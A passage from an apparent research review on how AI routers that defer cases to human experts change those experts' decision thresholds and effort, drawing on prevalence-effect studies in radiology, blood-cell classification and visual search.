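| 10% | Kept from 50% | 1.00 | 84% | 84% | 84% |

The observer is equally skilled in every row. If a router raised prevalence from 10% to 50%, an expert who adapted perfectly would nearly double their sensitivity and lose 14 percentage points of specificity. An expert whose sensitivity and specificity stayed the same would look more consistent but would judge only 72% of the queue correctly, compared with 84% for the expert who adapted. Stable sensitivity can therefore indicate that an expert has failed to adapt.

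The ideal threshold also depends on costs. If a miss is nine times as costly as a false positive, the two terms of ln β cancel at a prevalence of 10%, and the ideal threshold is 1.00. At a prevalence of 50%, it falls to −0.10, which gives a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 46%. The threshold moves by 1.10 in both examples because a constant cost ratio doesn't affect the size of the shift.

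Prevalence matters more when cases are hard, because the formula for c divides by d'. With a d' of 1 and misses and false alarms weighted equally, the ideal observer detects less than 5% of positives when prevalence is 10%, but 69% when prevalence is 50%. Routers tend to defer cases that are harder for both the expert and the model, so thresholds may matter more in a deferred set than in unrouted work.

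The formula assumes that only prevalence changes, but a router may also change the two curves. If an expert could extract from a scan everything the router used to select it, knowing that the router had deferred the scan would add nothing. The best answer for each scan would then be the same as before routing, whatever the queue's prevalence. The full shift is right if the router's choice is unrelated to the expert's evidence among positives and among negatives, taken separately, because the curves then keep their shape in the queue. Real experts are probably somewhere in between, because they and the models use some of the same features and miss others.

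### Missing rare targets

The best-known evidence that people respond to the share of positives comes from visual search, in which an observer looks for a target among other objects. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported that observers missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, or the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) lists later experiments that found it with baggage scans, driving hazards and medical images. The effect is difficult to reduce, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

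When targets are rare, observers raise their decision threshold, so they need more evidence before they call an ambiguous object a target. They also stop searching sooner, which is separate from the change in threshold.

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested whether the effect occurs in a working clinic. Over nine months, they slipped 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer, into the normal workflow of a hospital's breast screening service. This raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Each mammogram went to one of 14 radiologists, none of whom reported noticing an added case. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where prevalence was 50%.

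The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. Their false positive rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, but this difference was not statistically significant. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The images were identical in both settings, so case mix cannot explain the difference in miss rates.

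These rates correspond to a c of 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory, so the threshold became more liberal when cancer was common. But d' also rose, from about 1.4 to 1.8, which a threshold shift alone would not produce. With only 50 mammograms of each kind, the rise could be due to chance. It could also reflect differences between the settings, since the radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation would, if anything, have been higher in the clinic. They add that nobody can run the ideal experiment, because radiologists would notice at once if half of their screening patients had cancer, and a laboratory study at 1% would require them to read thousands of normal scans.

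Some studies report little or no effect of prevalence, often because of what they measured. In a 2003 laboratory experiment, Gur and colleagues found that prevalence did not change radiologists' area under the curve. This measure covers all possible thresholds, so it stays the same if a reader's threshold moves but their skill does not change. In 2008 they reanalysed the data and found that the radiologists' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence in a way that fits a threshold shift. A study that reports only the area under the curve therefore cannot show that an expert's sensitivity will be the same in a routed queue.

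### Reading sets with many positives

Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, compared radiologists' decisions in ordinary Swedish screening with decisions on the same mammograms in a set where half the women had cancer. The set contained 758 women's mammograms. Three study radiologists shared the reading, with two reads of every scan and a joint discussion if either read was positive. They did this first without AI and then, after a six-week break, with an AI system's scores and image markings. Nobody told them how common cancer was in the set. The values of d' and c here follow from the published counts:

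| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% | 80% | 2.4 | 0.93 |
| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% | 74% | 1.3 | −0.22 |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% | 80% | 1.8 | 0.20 |

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues believe that the study radiologists gradually realised how common cancer was and lowered their thresholds without being aware of it. The fall in c fits that explanation. Lowering their thresholds alone should have made them more accurate on a balanced set, but they were less accurate than the original radiologists because their d' was much lower.

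Several differences between the two settings could have lowered d'. The study radiologists were different people, and they had no access to earlier mammograms, biopsy history or reported symptoms. The comparison also favours the original radiologists, because their recalls helped determine which cancers doctors diagnosed. The formula exaggerates the fall in d' if cancers vary more in appearance than healthy breasts do. The 20-point rise in sensitivity therefore does not isolate the effect of prevalence.

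The AI moved the radiologists' threshold back towards its own. Its scores ran from 0 to 100, and an earlier study had set the cut-off to match an average radiologist's specificity in ordinary screening. After seeing the AI's output, the first and second readers changed 168 decisions from positive to negative and only six from negative to positive. About two-thirds of the 168 changes were right, but the radiologists detected 23 fewer cancers than without AI. If a router shows experts its scores, they may similarly adopt a threshold that suits the full mix of cases rather than the routed ones.

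In an older study, people did the routing. Willis (2012), in *Empirical evidence that disease prevalence may affect the performance of diagnostic tests*, analysed 967 X-rays from a British emergency department in which radiographers looked at each image first and put a red dot on those they considered abnormal. Junior doctors then interpreted every X-ray, and a radiologist's reading served as the reference. The doctors knew that a red dot meant a higher chance of an abnormality, but not how much higher:

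| | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red dot | 77% | 95.8% | 56.0% |
| No red dot | 13% | 78.3% | 92.3% |

The diagnostic odds ratio, which combines sensitivity and specificity into one measure of discrimination, was almost the same in both groups, at 37.3 and 36.1. The two groups also contained similar types of X-ray, such as ankles and wrists. Willis concludes that the doctors probably changed their threshold in response to the dot.

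Case mix could produce much of the same pattern, though. Abnormalities the radiographers spotted were probably easier for the doctors to see than those the radiographers missed, and normal X-rays with a red dot presumably looked suspicious. Sensitivity would then be higher and specificity lower in the red-dot group even if the doctors ignored the dots. Since no doctor read the same X-rays without the radiographers' marks, the study cannot separate the two effects.

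### Feedback and stated prevalence

To adjust a threshold correctly, an expert has to know that prevalence has changed. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) tested whether people can work this out for themselves. Blast cells are abnormal white blood cells that are often a sign of leukaemia. In the study, 25 novices and 21 professionals, mostly medical technologists, classified images of single cells as blast or non-blast. Three specialists had already classified the images and rated their difficulty.

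Each observer classified 360 images with feedback after every answer and another 360 without it, in random order. In both blocks, half of the first 120 images were blast cells, but only 20% of the remaining 240 were. The researchers told nobody about the change. The study's regression gives these average values of c:

| | 50% blast cells | 20% blast cells |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with feedback | −0.04 | 0.55 |
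| Novices without feedback | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Professionals with feedback | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Professionals without feedback | 0.48 | 0.43 |

Professionals and novices both became more conservative with feedback, and neither group changed significantly without it. The professionals' shift was about half the size of the novices' and corresponds to a fall in sensitivity from roughly 77% to 70%. Professionals who examined more than 1,000 blood smears a year adjusted with feedback just as those who examined fewer than 500 did.

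Lyu and colleagues suggest that feedback works because people try to balance their two kinds of error. An observer with a d' of 2 and a threshold at the midpoint misclassifies 16% of positives and 16% of negatives. When positives make up 20% of cases, the observer makes about 3 misses and 13 false positives per 100 cases. Feedback makes the imbalance obvious, and the observer responds by calling fewer cases positive.

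A threshold learned with feedback also persisted after the feedback stopped. Professionals who did the feedback block first kept their conservative threshold in the next block, where blast cells again made up half of the images. Their c averaged 0.55 in that block and did not change significantly between the first and last 60 images. With a d' of 1.5, such a threshold reduces sensitivity to 58%, from 77% with the ideal threshold, and lowers accuracy by about 3 percentage points. Professionals who did the block without feedback first were also conservative from the start, possibly because of their experience at work.

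An expert who moves from unrouted work to a queue with more positives could be in the same position if they learn the correct diagnosis months later or never. Lyu and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in large hospitals. An automated analyser screens the blood samples, a technologist sees a set with a higher share of abnormal cells, and a pathologist sees a set with a still higher share. The technologist and the pathologist may both know that abnormal cells are less common in the original samples than in what they see.

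Without feedback, people sometimes move their thresholds in the opposite direction. In experiments by Levari and colleagues, which Lyu and colleagues review, observers judged whether dots on a scale from blue to purple were blue. As blue dots became rarer, observers called more of the ambiguous dots blue. The same happened when they judged whether faces were threatening and whether research proposals were unethical. Levari and colleagues named this prevalence-induced concept change. When Lyu and colleagues gave feedback in the same kind of colour task, the usual prevalence effect returned.

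Telling people the prevalence can shift their decision thresholds even without feedback. In an earlier study by Trueblood and colleagues, novices and experts did the blast-cell task with a stated prevalence and no feedback, and both groups became more conservative when blast cells were rare. The researchers analysed the answers with a model in which evidence builds up until it reaches one of two decision boundaries. Novices mainly started closer to the boundary for the answer they expected. Among experts, prevalence had more effect on how the evidence built up, which suggests that it changed their evaluation of each image.

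Indirect information can have a similar effect, although it does not always improve decisions. In *Increasing prevalence expectation in thoracic radiology leads to overcall*, 33 radiologists searched for signs of cancer in 47 chest X-rays, 10 of which showed a nodule. The researchers described the patients as people with previous cancer, people with no history or visa applicants. According to Lyu and colleagues, expecting more cancer lowered the radiologists' specificity without significantly changing their sensitivity. With only 10 nodules, however, the study could easily have missed a modest change in sensitivity.

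Reed, Ryan and colleagues, in *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, gave 22 experienced radiologists identical sets of 30 chest X-rays, half of them abnormal, but led them to expect different numbers of abnormal ones. Health Imaging, a trade publication, reported no evidence that these expectations affected the radiologists' interpretative skills, in *Radiologists accuracy unaffected by expected findings*. But *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* notes that radiologists who expected more abnormalities looked longer at the normal X-rays. The experiment used the same kind of analysis as Gur's 2003 study, so the radiologists' thresholds may have changed even if their skill did not.

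Experts and novices moved in opposite directions in Zhang, Hung and colleagues' *Hip fracture or not?* (2023). The experts were radiologists, orthopaedists and emergency physicians, and the novices were medical students and doctors from other specialties. They judged sets of 50 hip X-rays without feedback or information about prevalence. Fractures appeared in 80% of one set and 20% of the other:

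| | Misses at 80% | Misses at 20% | False positives at 80% | False positives at 20% | Change in c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 19.7% | 23.6% | 24.7% | 22.2% | +0.12 |
| Novices | 27.9% | 24.6% | 27.7% | 29.9% | −0.11 |

When fractures were rare, the experts became slightly less willing to report one, and the novices became slightly more willing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that experts have learned through years of practice to track prevalence, whereas novices may assume that about half the images show a fracture. They also suggest that the novices may have feared missing a fracture more than raising a false alarm.

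The evidence for this reversal is weak. The difference between the groups was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and neither group's shift was significant on its own. The two sets shared only 15 images, five of which showed fractures, so differences in the images could explain shifts this small.

### The galaxy experiment

The clearest case of people moving their thresholds the wrong way is the galaxy experiment by Pesenti and colleagues. The lay participants were less accurate on whichever class made up most of their queue, which is the reverse of the classic prevalence effect, in which people do worst on the rare class. In the following table, two of the accuracies on non-smooth galaxies (78% and 65%) and all of the figures in the last column are calculated from the published averages:

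| Smooth galaxies in the queue | Accuracy on smooth | Accuracy on non-smooth | Overall accuracy | Images called smooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 62% | 86% | 65% | 57% |
| 50% | 72% | 78% | 75% | 47% |
| 10% | 79% | 65% | 66% | 40% |

Participants' ability to tell the galaxies apart hardly varied, with d' between 1.2 and 1.4 in all three conditions, but their thresholds shifted. As the share of smooth galaxies fell from 90% to 10%, c moved from 0.39 to −0.22 (counting smooth as positive), which means that participants became more willing to call a galaxy smooth. Their answers stayed close to an even split even though the queues were far from even.

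This lowered participants' accuracy. If they had kept their sensitivity and specificity from the balanced queue, they would have been right on 73% of the mostly smooth queue and 77% of the mostly non-smooth one, 8 and 11 percentage points more than they achieved. Anyone who always gave the majority answer would have been right on 90%.

Pesenti and colleagues think the cause may be the test-taker's effect. Students in a multiple-choice exam expect the correct options to vary, so a long run of the same option makes them doubt answers that are right. To look for this effect, the researchers examined trials on which participants gave a different answer from the one before. In the unbalanced queues, but not in the balanced one, the new answer was less likely to be right the longer the run of identical answers before it.

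This decline could also occur if participants judged every image independently. In the queue that was 90% smooth, about 98% of "smooth" answers were right, but only about 20% of "non-smooth" answers were. Participants answered "smooth" more often, so long runs were more often runs of "smooth", and a change after a long run was usually a change to "non-smooth", which was usually wrong. The statistical model accounted for the participant and the image but not for which answer the participant changed to. Pesenti and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory and inconclusive.

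The overall pattern also fits prevalence-induced concept change, in which people widen a category as its members become rare. Both explanations imply that participants compared the queue with an expected mix of answers. The instructions may have encouraged them to expect an even mix, since they saw six examples of each kind of galaxy before starting. Accuracy did not change over the 150 images, so there is no sign that fatigue caused the errors or that participants learned the true mix.

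Professionals may respond differently because they know from experience how common each class usually is. Without feedback, those in the blast-cell study kept roughly the same threshold when prevalence changed. Experts' decisions can still depend on recent cases. Alamudun, Paulus and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling sequential context effects in diagnostic interpretation of screening mammograms*, found that earlier decisions and eye movements helped predict the current decision for some of the 10 radiologists and trainees they studied, but they did not test whether a run of similar diagnoses made the next one less accurate.

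If professionals did respond like the galaxy participants, over-deferring a rare class would be especially harmful, because people would become less accurate on that class once it filled the queue. The chest X-ray routers that Pesenti and colleagues audited would not fill the queue with pneumothorax at 90% coverage, because it would still be a minority of the deferred images.

### Conditions that affect the direction and size of the shift

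Comparing each shift with the ideal one, ln β / d', puts these experiments on a common scale. In this table, a positive number means that readers became more conservative as positives became rarer, as an ideal observer would. The ideal shifts assume that the costs of errors stayed the same:

| Readers | Share of positives | Information about prevalence | Ideal shift in c | Actual shift in c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
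| Junior doctors (Willis) | 77% → 13% | Radiographer's mark | 1.5 | 1.11 |
| Radiologists (Evans and colleagues) | 50% → 1% | Clinical experience | 2.9 | 0.44 |
| Professionals (Lyu and colleagues) | 50% → 20% | Feedback | 0.9 | 0.26 |
| Professionals (Lyu and colleagues) | 50% → 20% | None | 0.9 | −0.05 |
| Experts (Zhang and colleagues) | 80% → 20% | None | 1.7 | 0.12 |
| Novices (Zhang and colleagues) | 80% → 20% | None | 2.1 | −0.11 |
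| Lay participants (Pesenti and colleagues) | 90% → 10% | None | 3.4 | −0.60 |

Information about prevalence seems to matter most to how far experts adjust their thresholds. The three largest shifts in the right direction occurred when readers had feedback, a mark on the image or experience of the setting. But these readers still shifted less than an ideal observer would, and part of the junior doctors' shift probably came from the case mix. If experts generally adjust this little, a routed queue with more positives is likely to leave them too reluctant to call cases positive.

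Expertise has a less consistent effect. Professionals can learn from experience roughly how prevalent positives are in their usual work, but a new router may change the prevalence and make their estimate wrong. In the blast-cell study, expertise reduced the response to feedback but did not eliminate it.

The direction of the shift may also depend on the type of task. Someone searching bags for weapons usually knows a target when they find one, and can infer from their own answers that weapons are rare. When the boundary between two categories is vague, as with blue and purple, observers who see few positives cannot easily tell whether positives are rare or their own standard is too strict. Medical images fall between these two cases. Lyu and colleagues found the classic prevalence effect to be more consistent across studies than concept change. Among three experiments on matching faces without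 feedback, one found a clear liberal shift at low prevalence, another found a small one, and the third found no significant change. This explanation remains tentative because no study has systematically varied how clear the categories are.

The cost of a miss can outweigh rarity altogether. Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues (2013), in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, had 10 radiologists and 10 novices look for three kinds of lesion in CT images of the lungs:

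| Lesion | Share of images | Radiologists' misses | Novices' misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulla, an air pocket that is usually harmless | 40% | 4.3% | 6.7% |
| Ground-glass nodule, sometimes an early cancer | 8% | 1.7% | 8.7% |
| Cancer | 2% | 1.5% | 11.5% |

Radiologists missed bullae, the common, harmless lesion, significantly more often than either of the rare, serious ones. The novices' miss rates did not differ significantly between lesions, so the radiologists probably did not miss bullae just because they were harder to see. The lesions were easy to distinguish, which limits what the experiment shows about difficult cases. Still, the radiologists' results fit the cost term in the formula for β, because a high cost for missing cancer lowers the ideal threshold even when cancer is rare.

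## Whether experts give routed cases more time and effort

An expert with a shorter queue could spend longer on each case, which might offset some of the added difficulty. This would work only if the organisation let the expert keep the saved time and the extra time improved the expert's decisions.

### Effort as part of the routing problem

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, treat human effort as something to allocate along with the cases. They write g(x) for the model's expected error on case x, and f(x, k) for the human error on it after k units of effort. A unit could be a minute of a doctor's time or one doctor's opinion. A planner with a total of B units divides the cases into a set S for the model and a set T for people, and chooses the effort k_x for each case in T so as to

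minimise Σ g(x) over S + Σ f(x, k_x) over T, subject to Σ k_x ≤ B.

Each case the AI handles itself (the set S) frees the expert's effort for the cases routed to them (the set T). The expert's chance of being right on case x is 1 − f(x, k_x), where f is the chance of error and k_x is the effort spent on the case. This chance depends on how many other cases the router defers, whereas the fixed-expert assumption treats it as constant for each case. If error falls with effort, a smaller queue makes the expert more accurate, which is a positive behaviour effect.

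Solving the full problem requires f for every case at every level of effort, so Raghu and colleagues simplify it by giving all the cases in T equal effort. If the model takes a share α of the N cases, each remaining case gets B / ((1 − α)N) units. Every case then has a triage score,

τ(x) = f(x, B / ((1 − α)N)) − g(x),

which is the expected human error minus the model's. The model takes the αN cases with the highest scores, and the planner tries different values of α to find the best.

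Suppose a doctor's error rate on a case is 10% after one minute and 5% after two, and the model's error rate is 7%. A router trained on one-minute decisions would leave the case with the model. But if automating half the caseload gave the doctor two minutes for each remaining case, the doctor would be the better choice.

Raghu and colleagues tested the method on photographs of the retina, which doctors and a neural network had graded for diabetic retinopathy. The reference was a diagnosis that several doctors had agreed on after discussion. Doctors were wrong on about 5.5% of images and the network on about 4%. Dividing the images between them reduced the error to about 3.5%. Partial automation also beat giving every image the same number of doctors' grades, whether the total allowed for one, two or three grades per image. The gain came even though doctors were less likely than the network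 to err on only about 5% of the images.

### More doctors or more time

In the retinopathy study, many doctors had already graded each test image independently. To simulate extra effort, Raghu and colleagues drew more of these grades at random for each image in T, averaged them and took the majority verdict. With a budget of one grade per image and two-thirds of the images automated, each remaining image would get three grades. In this replay evaluation, each doctor's accuracy on an image stays fixed and only the number of votes changes, so the result does not show that a doctor becomes more accurate with more time.

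Extra votes help when most doctors would get the image right. If three doctors each have an independent 20% chance of error, their majority verdict is wrong 10.4% of the time. If each has a 60% chance of error, the majority is wrong 64.8% of the time, which is worse than relying on one doctor. The benefit therefore depends on how difficulty varies across the queue as well as on its average. If doctors have a 35% chance of error on every image, three votes reduce the error rate to 28%. If they have a 10% chance on half the images and 60% on the rest, the average is still 35%, but three votes reduce it only to 34%.

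A doctor who looks at a case for three times as long may find a lesion they overlooked at first, but may also repeat a misjudgement that a colleague would not have made. Raghu and colleagues note that the gains could in principle come from more time per doctor or from more doctors, and that their data measure only the effect of adding doctors.

### What happens to the saved time

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports reading times from German breast screening, where software tagged unsuspicious exams as normal. The software tagged 59.4% of the exams that at least one radiologist read with it. Radiologists still read the tagged exams, but spent an average of 39 seconds on each, compared with 67 seconds on the others.

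At those speeds, 1,000 exams take 14 hours. Suppose the software now clears the 594 tagged exams alone, and the radiologists keep working 14 hours:

| Arrangement | Untagged exams read in 14 hours | Average time per untagged exam |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists read all 1,000 exams, as before | 406 | 67 seconds |
| Radiologists spend the saved time on the remaining exams | 406 | 124 seconds |
| The programme refills the hours at the existing pace | 752 | 67 seconds |
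| The programme refills the caseload to 1,000 exams | 1,000 | 50 seconds |

In the second row, each difficult exam gets almost twice as much time as before. In the last two rows, the caseload contains only exams that the software could not clear, and the time per exam either stays the same or falls by a quarter. It falls because a target of 1,000 exams was reasonable only when more than half of them were quick to read. An earlier version of the European screening guidelines, for example, recommended reading 60 exams an hour. At that pace, radiologists would have 60 seconds for each untagged exam, less than the 67 seconds they took in Germany.

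Radiologists may also spend the saved time on other work. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, estimate that radiologists at Norwegian breast centres spend only 9% of their working time reading screening mammograms, so their other duties could easily fill any time a router saved.

### Recent measurements of reading time

In the German data, radiologists spent longer on exams that the software had not tagged as normal, but this doesn't show that routing caused the difference. Untagged exams are probably harder, and radiologists could see the "normal" tag, which may have encouraged them to read tagged exams faster. Eisemann and colleagues could not measure reading times without the software, so it is unclear how much each explanation contributed.

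The same study gives some evidence that a second look can improve detection. When a radiologist judged an exam unsuspicious but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to reconsider. The median reading time for highly suspicious exams was 99 seconds, compared with 16 for exams tagged normal and 30 for those in between. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The alert also marked the suspicious area, so radiologists had help beyond the extra time.

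In Norway, where radiologists do the routing, they also spend more time on the routed exams. Two radiologists read every exam, and any exam that either finds suspicious goes to a consensus meeting. Hovda and colleagues reported that an individual reading took an average of 41 seconds and a consensus discussion 2 minutes 12 seconds. The discussion involves two or three radiologists, so it adds opinions as well as time.

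Replacing one of two readers with AI can shift human work towards contested exams. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that, in a simulation of this change, ordinary human readings fell by 46.4%, while arbitration readings, which settle these exams, rose by 60.3%. The published totals imply that each arbitration reading counts as five ordinary ones. On that basis, arbitration's share of human reading time would rise from 13% to 32%.

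When AI assists with every case instead of routing some to experts, readers do not necessarily spend the time they save on the difficult ones. In a study from Singapore, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* (2025), AI assistance shortened readings by an average of 18.0 seconds for non-malignant mammograms and 11.1 seconds for malignant ones. Malignant cases received a larger share of the total reading time, but readers spent less time on each one than they did without AI.

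None of these studies timed the same radiologists on the same exams with and without a router, so they cannot separate the effect of routing on effort from the effect of case mix.

### Expected prevalence and viewing time

Experiments with chest X-rays avoid the problem of case mix by keeping the images the same and changing only what radiologists expect. Reed and colleagues told radiologists to expect 9, 15 or 22 abnormal images out of 30. Reed, Chow and colleagues used a similar design in *Can prevalence expectations drive radiologists' behavior?* (2014). *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* brings together the viewing times for the normal images from both studies and uses them to estimate how much of each image the radiologists searched:

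| Share of images the radiologists expected to be abnormal | Average viewing time in the two studies | Estimated share of the image searched |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8.5 and 10.3 seconds | 45% and 56% |
| 50% | 14.5 and 14.9 seconds | 77% and 81% |
| 73% | 18.3 and 17.1 seconds | 97% and 93% |

Viewing time roughly doubled for the same images, so the increase came from a change in the viewers' effort. A router that raised prevalence might do the same, provided that the experts knew or noticed. One that lowered prevalence might make them look for less time.

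The estimates in the last column come from a model in which a radiologist keeps searching until the chance of an undiscovered lesion is low enough. If π is the expected prevalence and p is the share of possible locations already searched without success, that chance is

(1 − p)π / (1 − pπ).

In both studies, the viewing times fit a radiologist who stops searching when the chance that the image contains an undetected abnormality falls just below 20%. A radiologist who expects 30% of images to be abnormal reaches that point after searching about half the image, while one who expects 73% has to search almost all of it.

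The accuracy results make this explanation doubtful. If radiologists had searched only half the image when they expected few lesions, they should have missed about half of the lesions. But in the first study, longer viewing did not detectably improve accuracy. A review of lung cancer detection, *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*, likewise concludes that prevalence expectations did not affect diagnostic performance. The radiologists may have used the extra seconds to recheck areas they had already searched. The 20% stopping point also cannot apply to breast screening, where the chance of cancer is below 1% before the radiologist looks at the image.

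Littlefair, Brennan and Reed also found, in *Does Expectation of Abnormality Affect the Search Pattern of Radiologists*, that radiologists searched chest X-rays for longer when they expected more of them to be abnormal, and looked longer at the lesions they correctly identified. In *Increasing prevalence expectation in thoracic radiology leads to overcall*, expecting more cancer lowered specificity, so radiologists may spend some of this extra time on normal features that they then report as lesions.

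Fanshawe, Phillips and colleagues (2016), in *Do prevalence expectations affect patterns of visual search and decision-making*, tested the effect of prevalence expectations when viewing time was fixed. Thirteen trainee radiologists watched ten 30-second videos that moved through the colon at a fixed speed. Half showed a polyp. Each trainee watched the same videos three times, after being told that they came from a population in which 20%, 50% or 80% of cases were abnormal.

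Trainees' eye movements barely differed between the three levels of expected prevalence, and at each level they took about half a second to look at a polyp after it appeared. They detected 71% of polyps when they expected a prevalence of 20%, 86% at 50% and 75% at 80%. The rise from 71% to 86% was statistically significant, but Fanshawe and colleagues caution that it came from two of the five polyps and did not continue at 80%. The experiment cannot show whether more time would have helped, because the trainees could not slow down, pause or rewind the video.

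*Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* (2026) reviews laboratory research in which people told to prioritise accuracy responded more slowly and detected more targets. It also describes instructions that shortened searches and reduced both detections and false alarms. Search time and the decision threshold may therefore change together, so a higher detection rate after a longer search does not by itself prove that people are better at telling targets from non-targets.

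### Performance and satisfaction under AI delegation

People can do better on routed cases without working harder if the router sends them cases that suit them. *Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues, 2023) tested a router based on the method of Raghu and colleagues. One network classified distorted photographs into 16 categories, and another predicted whether a person would classify each photograph correctly. The system sent a photograph to the person when it estimated that the person was more likely than the classifier to be right.

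The researchers then randomly assigned 196 online participants to three groups. One group knew that an AI had delegated its 20 images, the second received delegated images without knowing it, and the third received images drawn at random from the whole test set:

| Group | Accuracy | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | Confidence in own ability (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated images, participants informed | 84.5% | 3.65 | 5.29 |
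| Delegated images, participants not informed | 83.7% | 3.62 | 5.37 |
| Random images | 67.1% | 3.35 | 4.63 |

The two delegation groups did not differ significantly on any of these measures. The AI was only 60% accurate on the delegated images, so the router had selected images that were hard for the AI but relatively easy for people. When people handled those images and the AI handled the rest, accuracy was 80.0%, compared with 75.8% for the AI alone.

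Hemmer and colleagues attribute the gains in accuracy partly to participants' greater confidence in their ability. But participants rated their confidence after they had classified the images, so it may simply reflect how easy the images were. The researchers did not measure time or effort, so the experiment does not test Bondi and colleagues' conjecture that people concentrate harder on deferred images.

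The gain of about 17 percentage points also does not show that people behaved differently, because the groups saw different images. All of it could come from the deferred images being easier for people. The published accuracies imply that the router deferred about 17% of the test set, so each person in the random group would have seen three or four of the deferred images. Comparing the groups on those images alone would show whether delegation changed how people performed.

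### When more time cannot help

Extra time doesn't help once an expert has extracted everything useful from a case. Suppose a scan is so blurred that 30% of the scans that look exactly like it come from patients with cancer. The best possible answer is "no cancer", and it will be wrong 30% of the time, however long the radiologist looks. In the notation of Raghu and colleagues, the error rate f(x, k) stays at 30% as k increases.

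The search model can also allow for lesions that a radiologist looks at but fails to recognise. Let r be the chance of missing a lesion in a complete search, and suppose there are no false positives. The chance that a lesion is present after an unsuccessful search is then

rπ / (1 − π + rπ).

With a prevalence of 50% and a miss rate of r = 0.3, the chance that a lesion is present after a complete search finds none is 23%. If the misses are random lapses, two complete searches together miss only 9% of lesions, and the chance falls to 8%. If the misses occur because 30% of lesions are invisible on the image, a second search leaves the chance at 23%. At a prevalence of 5%, the chance after one search would be only 1.6% with the same r, so a router that raises prevalence can leave an expert with much more doubt after an equally thorough search.

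Trainees in the colon experiment missed polyps in 44 of 194 viewings, and the eye-tracking data indicate that they had looked at the polyp in at least 35 of those. Searching more of the screen would not have prevented these misses, but more time to examine the polyp might have prevented some of them.

A planner should give the next minute to the case where it will reduce the chance of error most, which may not be the case experts are most likely to get wrong. Suppose radiologists have a 30% error rate on both blurred scans and scans with small lesions, and a second minute per scan lowers the rate to 20% for small lesions but doesn't change it for blurred scans. Spending a second minute on 100 scans of each kind takes 200 extra minutes and prevents about 10 errors. Spending it only on the scans with small lesions prevents the same number in 100 minutes.

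A predicted error rate does not show whether a case is difficult because a lesion is easy to overlook or because the image lacks the information needed for a diagnosis. Raghu and colleagues trained their network to predict human error from disagreement between doctors, which can be high in both kinds of case. When the image lacks the necessary information, an earlier scan or another test may reduce the error, but further study of the same image would not.

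## How experts respond to being told that the AI deferred

An expert who knows that the AI deferred a case may judge it differently, even if given no extra time. Replay evaluation cannot detect this change.

### What an expert can learn from the message

A well-informed expert can infer from a deferral message that the case is probably harder than average and that the model found no decisive evidence for either answer.

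Whether being told that the AI deferred should change the expert's answer depends on how often the router defers positives and negatives. If, within each class, the router's choice is unrelated to the expert's own evidence, the expert should multiply the odds of a positive by P(deferred | positive) / P(deferred | negative), the ratio from the queue-prevalence formula. When the two rates are equal, the ratio is 1 and the answer should stay the same, though the expert may still have good reason to look longer or ask a colleague.

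Being told that the AI deferred can matter most when a case looks clear to the expert. Suppose 1,000 scans look normal to a radiologist, and 10 of them show disease. The model clears 904, including 4 with disease, and defers the other 96, including 6 with disease. Learning that the model deferred a normal-looking scan should raise the radiologist's estimate of the chance of disease from 1% to about 6%, which might justify a second look.

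When a queue contains only deferred cases, labeling each one as deferred adds no information for an expert who knows how the router works. An expert who doesn't know has to guess what the label means and may be wrong.

### Taking silence for a negative finding

Experts may mistake a deferral for a sign that the model found nothing. In a system that only raises alerts, the absence of an alert does provide evidence of a negative. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, asked 152 lay participants in four experiments to search 300 mammograms each, 30 of which contained a simulated cancer. In two of the experiments, an alert appeared on 20 of the 30 mammograms with cancer and 90 of the 270 without, and the remaining mammograms carried no message. Cancer was therefore present in 18% of the mammograms with an alert and 5% of those without one.

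Participants were less willing to report cancer when there was no alert, which these figures justify. The difference was larger in the other two experiments, where mammograms without an alert carried a message that cancer was absent or not likely. The results for missed cancers were less consistent. In one of the experiments where mammograms without an alert carried no message, participants missed more cancers with an alert than without one. No group worked without AI, so the study cannot show whether the lack of an alert made people less willing to report cancer or alerts made them more willing.

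In these experiments, silence from the AI was a reason to halve the odds of cancer. An expert who wrongly applied the same reasoning to deferrals could miss many positives. Suppose an expert has a d' of 1 and half the cases in the queue are positive. If false positives and false negatives are equally serious, the ideal threshold gives a sensitivity and specificity of 69% each. If the expert halves the odds because the model gave no answer, sensitivity falls to 42% and specificity rises to 88%.

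### Deferral messages on wildlife photographs

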